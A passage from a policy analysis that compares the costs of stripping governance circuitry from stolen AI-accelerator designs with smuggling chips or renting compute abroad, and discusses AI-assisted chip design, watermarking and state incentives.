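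The published task that most resembles stripping is one of the four designs in *Design Conductor 2.0*. The agent had to modify an existing network switch so that it could sum numbers from several accelerators while still forwarding ordinary traffic. The job took less than four hours, and its tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) cost a fifteenth as much as those for the agent's new accelerator, which took 80 hours. The humans had to give much more detailed instructions for the edit than for the new designs, including where in the switch to attach the new circuits. Someone removing a governance block would first have to work out where it connects to the rest of the chip.

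The same method makes both kinds of work cheaper. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of more than 40 systems, describes agents searching for promising solutions while conventional solvers and simulators check them. An edited circuit is checked against the original, and a new chip against a software model. This doesn't always require stolen files. *Automating Hardware Design and Verification from Architectural Papers* (2025) describes a system that turns academic papers, especially ones about AI accelerators, into synthesisable code with functional tests.

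Agents have also started designing analogue circuits, which are among the hardest parts of a port. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), general-purpose coding agents write programs that draw the circuits, then run the simulations and layout checks. People supply the specification and comment at set milestones. The work uses SKY130, an open 130-nanometre process, so it is weak evidence about high-speed links at 7 nanometres, where small differences between transistors cause much bigger problems.

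All these designs are small. *Design Conductor 2.0* estimates that its accelerator would cover 5.7 square millimetres on a 16-nanometre process, under 1% of the area of an H100. By contrast, SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's MI455X has 320 billion transistors on 12 logic dies. Verification and timing used most of the agent's budget, much as they do for human teams. The agent's developers found human review was the main bottleneck.

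AI costs little compared with the rest of the project. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* reports that the agent's first simple processor took "many tens of billions of tokens". At an assumed $1 per million tokens, 50 billion tokens would cost $50,000, while a set of 7-nanometre masks costs at least $10 million, or 200 times as much.

Cheaper engineering weakens the case for stealing a design. If AI cut every engineering cost in the middle case to a tenth, which nobody has shown on a large accelerator, a new design would cost about $22 million. Porting a stolen design would cost $11 million, and finding the governance circuitry, editing it out and verifying the result would cost $3.5 million. Copying would then save about $7 million of engineering, less than the assumed $10 million cost of acquiring the files. The buyer would still have to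 pay about $310 million to make the chips. The main reason to prefer the copy would be its performance or its software.

### Smuggling finished chips

Smuggling is the alternative with the longest record. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a median estimate of 466,000 chips for the same two years, with the computing power of about 660,000 H100s (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be roughly a third of China's total.

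Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. The first started from chips that had left legitimate supply chains, according to indictments and news reports, and gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplied the number of Chinese resellers by their likely sales and gave 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend on how much smuggling has gone undetected. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected between 10% and 80% of all smuggling.

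According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's trade records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Smuggled chips are expensive. In two of the deals that Epoch AI lists, 2,400 chips sold for $120 million and 4,800 for $230 million, or about $50,000 each, a price that probably includes the servers. If a server adds an assumed $10,000 to each copied chip, the middle case gives a cost of $13,100 per copy plus $195 million in fixed costs. Copying then becomes cheaper at

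195,000,000 / (50,000 − 13,100) ≈ 5,300 chips

If porting slows the copies so much that three do the work of two originals, the threshold rises to the equivalent of about 6,400 smuggled chips. Both numbers are far below the smuggling estimates, so the price of smuggled chips can't explain why buyers still use them. Smuggled chips work on arrival, run the maker's software and take no wafers from SMIC, which already has more customers than it can serve.

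A working mandate would change this comparison by making smuggled chips harder to use. The chips smuggled so far run without a regulator's permit. If future accelerators stopped working after ninety days without one, a smuggler would have to tamper with every chip or find a way to keep obtaining permits. Buyers would turn first to the ungoverned chips already in China, but a stripped design would become more attractive as those chips aged.

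Location checks could also make smuggling harder without any licence block. Tavenner reports that when researchers at CSET compared timed location checks with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar. Location checks would miss a chip made from a stripped design, because it was never on the exporter's list.

### Renting computing abroad

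Renting is far cheaper for a small buyer. At an assumed $2 an hour, an H100 costs about $17,500 a year, so renting 1,000 for two years would cost $35 million. That is less than a fifth of the fixed costs of a stripped chip, and the rent covers the servers, building and electricity. Renting 100,000 chips for three years would cost about $5.3 billion, several times the cost of making that many stripped chips and putting them in servers.

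Epoch AI notes that American export controls generally let Chinese customers use chips in foreign data centres, subject to limits on who the customers are and what they do. But the host country might belong to the agreement, the chips' governance blocks would be working, and a cloud company would be keeping records. Renting therefore suits customers whose projects are allowed, but it is hardly an alternative for a project that the agreement forbids.

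### What a copied chip still lacks

An accelerator needs drivers, which let a computer control it, and kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication. Software accounted for $314 million of IBS's $725 million estimate for a 2-nanometre chip, more than any other part that Tom's Hardware mentions. A copy that behaves exactly like the original can in principle use the original's software, which may be the largest saving from copying a popular chip.

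Porting the design to another fab adds software work if it changes the memory, links or number of cores, because the drivers and firmware must change too. The leaked files may not include the firmware. The copy's owner also gets no updates when a new AI framework appears or someone discovers a security flaw. A state can employ programmers to do this work for its own data centres, whereas a company trying to sell copied chips would have to persuade customers to rely on them.

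AI is reducing the value of compatibility too. Chun (2026), in *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, observes that leading models write correct kernels for most simple tests in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, but do badly on accelerators they have rarely seen. Chun built a group of agents that studied the documentation for one such chip, FuriosaAI's RNGD, and ran experiments on it. In 12 days, the agents made three kernels run an average of 9.3 times as fast as the official versions. Each final kernel takes at most 1.25 times as long as the chip needs just to move the model's weights.

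Three kernels for one model are a small part of a software system. Still, the result helps an independent designer more than a copier, because the independent designer has the bigger software problem.

### Tracing a copy

A designer can add a watermark, a harmless feature that identifies the design or a particular copy of it. For example, the designer could make 64 arbitrary yes-or-no choices about how the chip responds to meaningless instructions. If an unrelated chip had an even chance of matching each choice, the chance of matching all 64 would be about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. Giving each licensee a different set of choices would also show whose copy had leaked.

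Porting destroys a watermark in the layout, and synthesis discards one in the signal names. A watermark in the chip's behaviour survives both unless the engineers find and change it. Old bugs are also evidence of copying, since two teams rarely make the same obscure mistake independently.

A laboratory can also examine the inside of a chip. Yole Group sells an analysis of Nvidia's H200 that identifies the compute array, memory interface and caches on the die. A port would move these blocks around, but their number and organisation could still resemble the original. Such a resemblance would be good grounds for suspicion but weak proof of copying, because competing accelerators often have similar parts.

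The investigators would first need to obtain a chip. A state could try to prevent this by keeping every copy in guarded data centres, though that gets harder as production grows. If each of 100,000 chips independently had a one-in-100,000 chance of reaching a foreign laboratory, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

Getting caught can cost a company more than the engineering does. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that in March 2026 American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. A company that made stripped chips could face similar charges against its staff, lawsuits from the design's owner, and the loss of foreign suppliers and customers. If the chance of discovery were 20% and the resulting loss $3 billion (both figures are assumptions), the expected loss would be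 $600 million, more than the entire middle estimate for making 100,000 chips.

A state that removes the circuitry mainly risks diplomatic retaliation, which Aarne and Petrie count on. Ansari also relies on detection, arguing that no chip can be completely tamper-proof, so governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do. The threat of retaliation does little to deter a state that never joined the agreement and already faces the strictest export controls.

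### A small firm, a large company and a state

A small firm has almost no reason to strip the governance circuitry from a design. It can rent the computing power it needs, and it couldn't afford the masks and porting even if someone gave it the design files. AI does let very small teams reach tape-out. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends with consumer AI subscriptions, went from empty code repositories to a submitted chip in five weeks. But that chip went onto a community shuttle, where many small designs share the cost of one set of masks, and no such arrangement exists for making 100,000 accelerators.

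A large chip company could afford the whole operation, but it has more to lose from exposure and can usually design its own accelerator. The exception might be a company that foreign governments have already cut off and whose domestic customers badly want Nvidia-compatible chips.

Only a state could treat a few hundred million dollars as unimportant, order a fab to free up capacity and protect the people involved. China is the obvious case. It already has capable designers but lacks manufacturing capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that Huawei would produce about 5% of Nvidia's total AI computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027, even if it raised output from 800,000 chips to four million.

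A stolen design might let China get more work out of each wafer, though it would not supply more wafers. Suppose the copy did 30% more useful work per wafer than the latest Ascend, an assumption that may be generous after a port. The 4,000 wafers in the earlier example would then yield the equivalent of 30,000 extra accelerators, or 1,200 extra wafers. If China could buy those wafers at $15,000 each, the stolen design would save it only $18 million on silicon, and the port would not be worth its cost. If no more wafers were available at any price, the alternative would be to smuggle 30,000 chips for about $1.5 billion, and the stolen design would be much cheaper.

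Chinese engineers could get part of that gain without copying the chip. They could use the source code to study how Nvidia schedules instructions or arranges its caches, then apply the same ideas in the next Ascend. They would keep their own software, avoid most of the work of a port, and have no governance block to remove.
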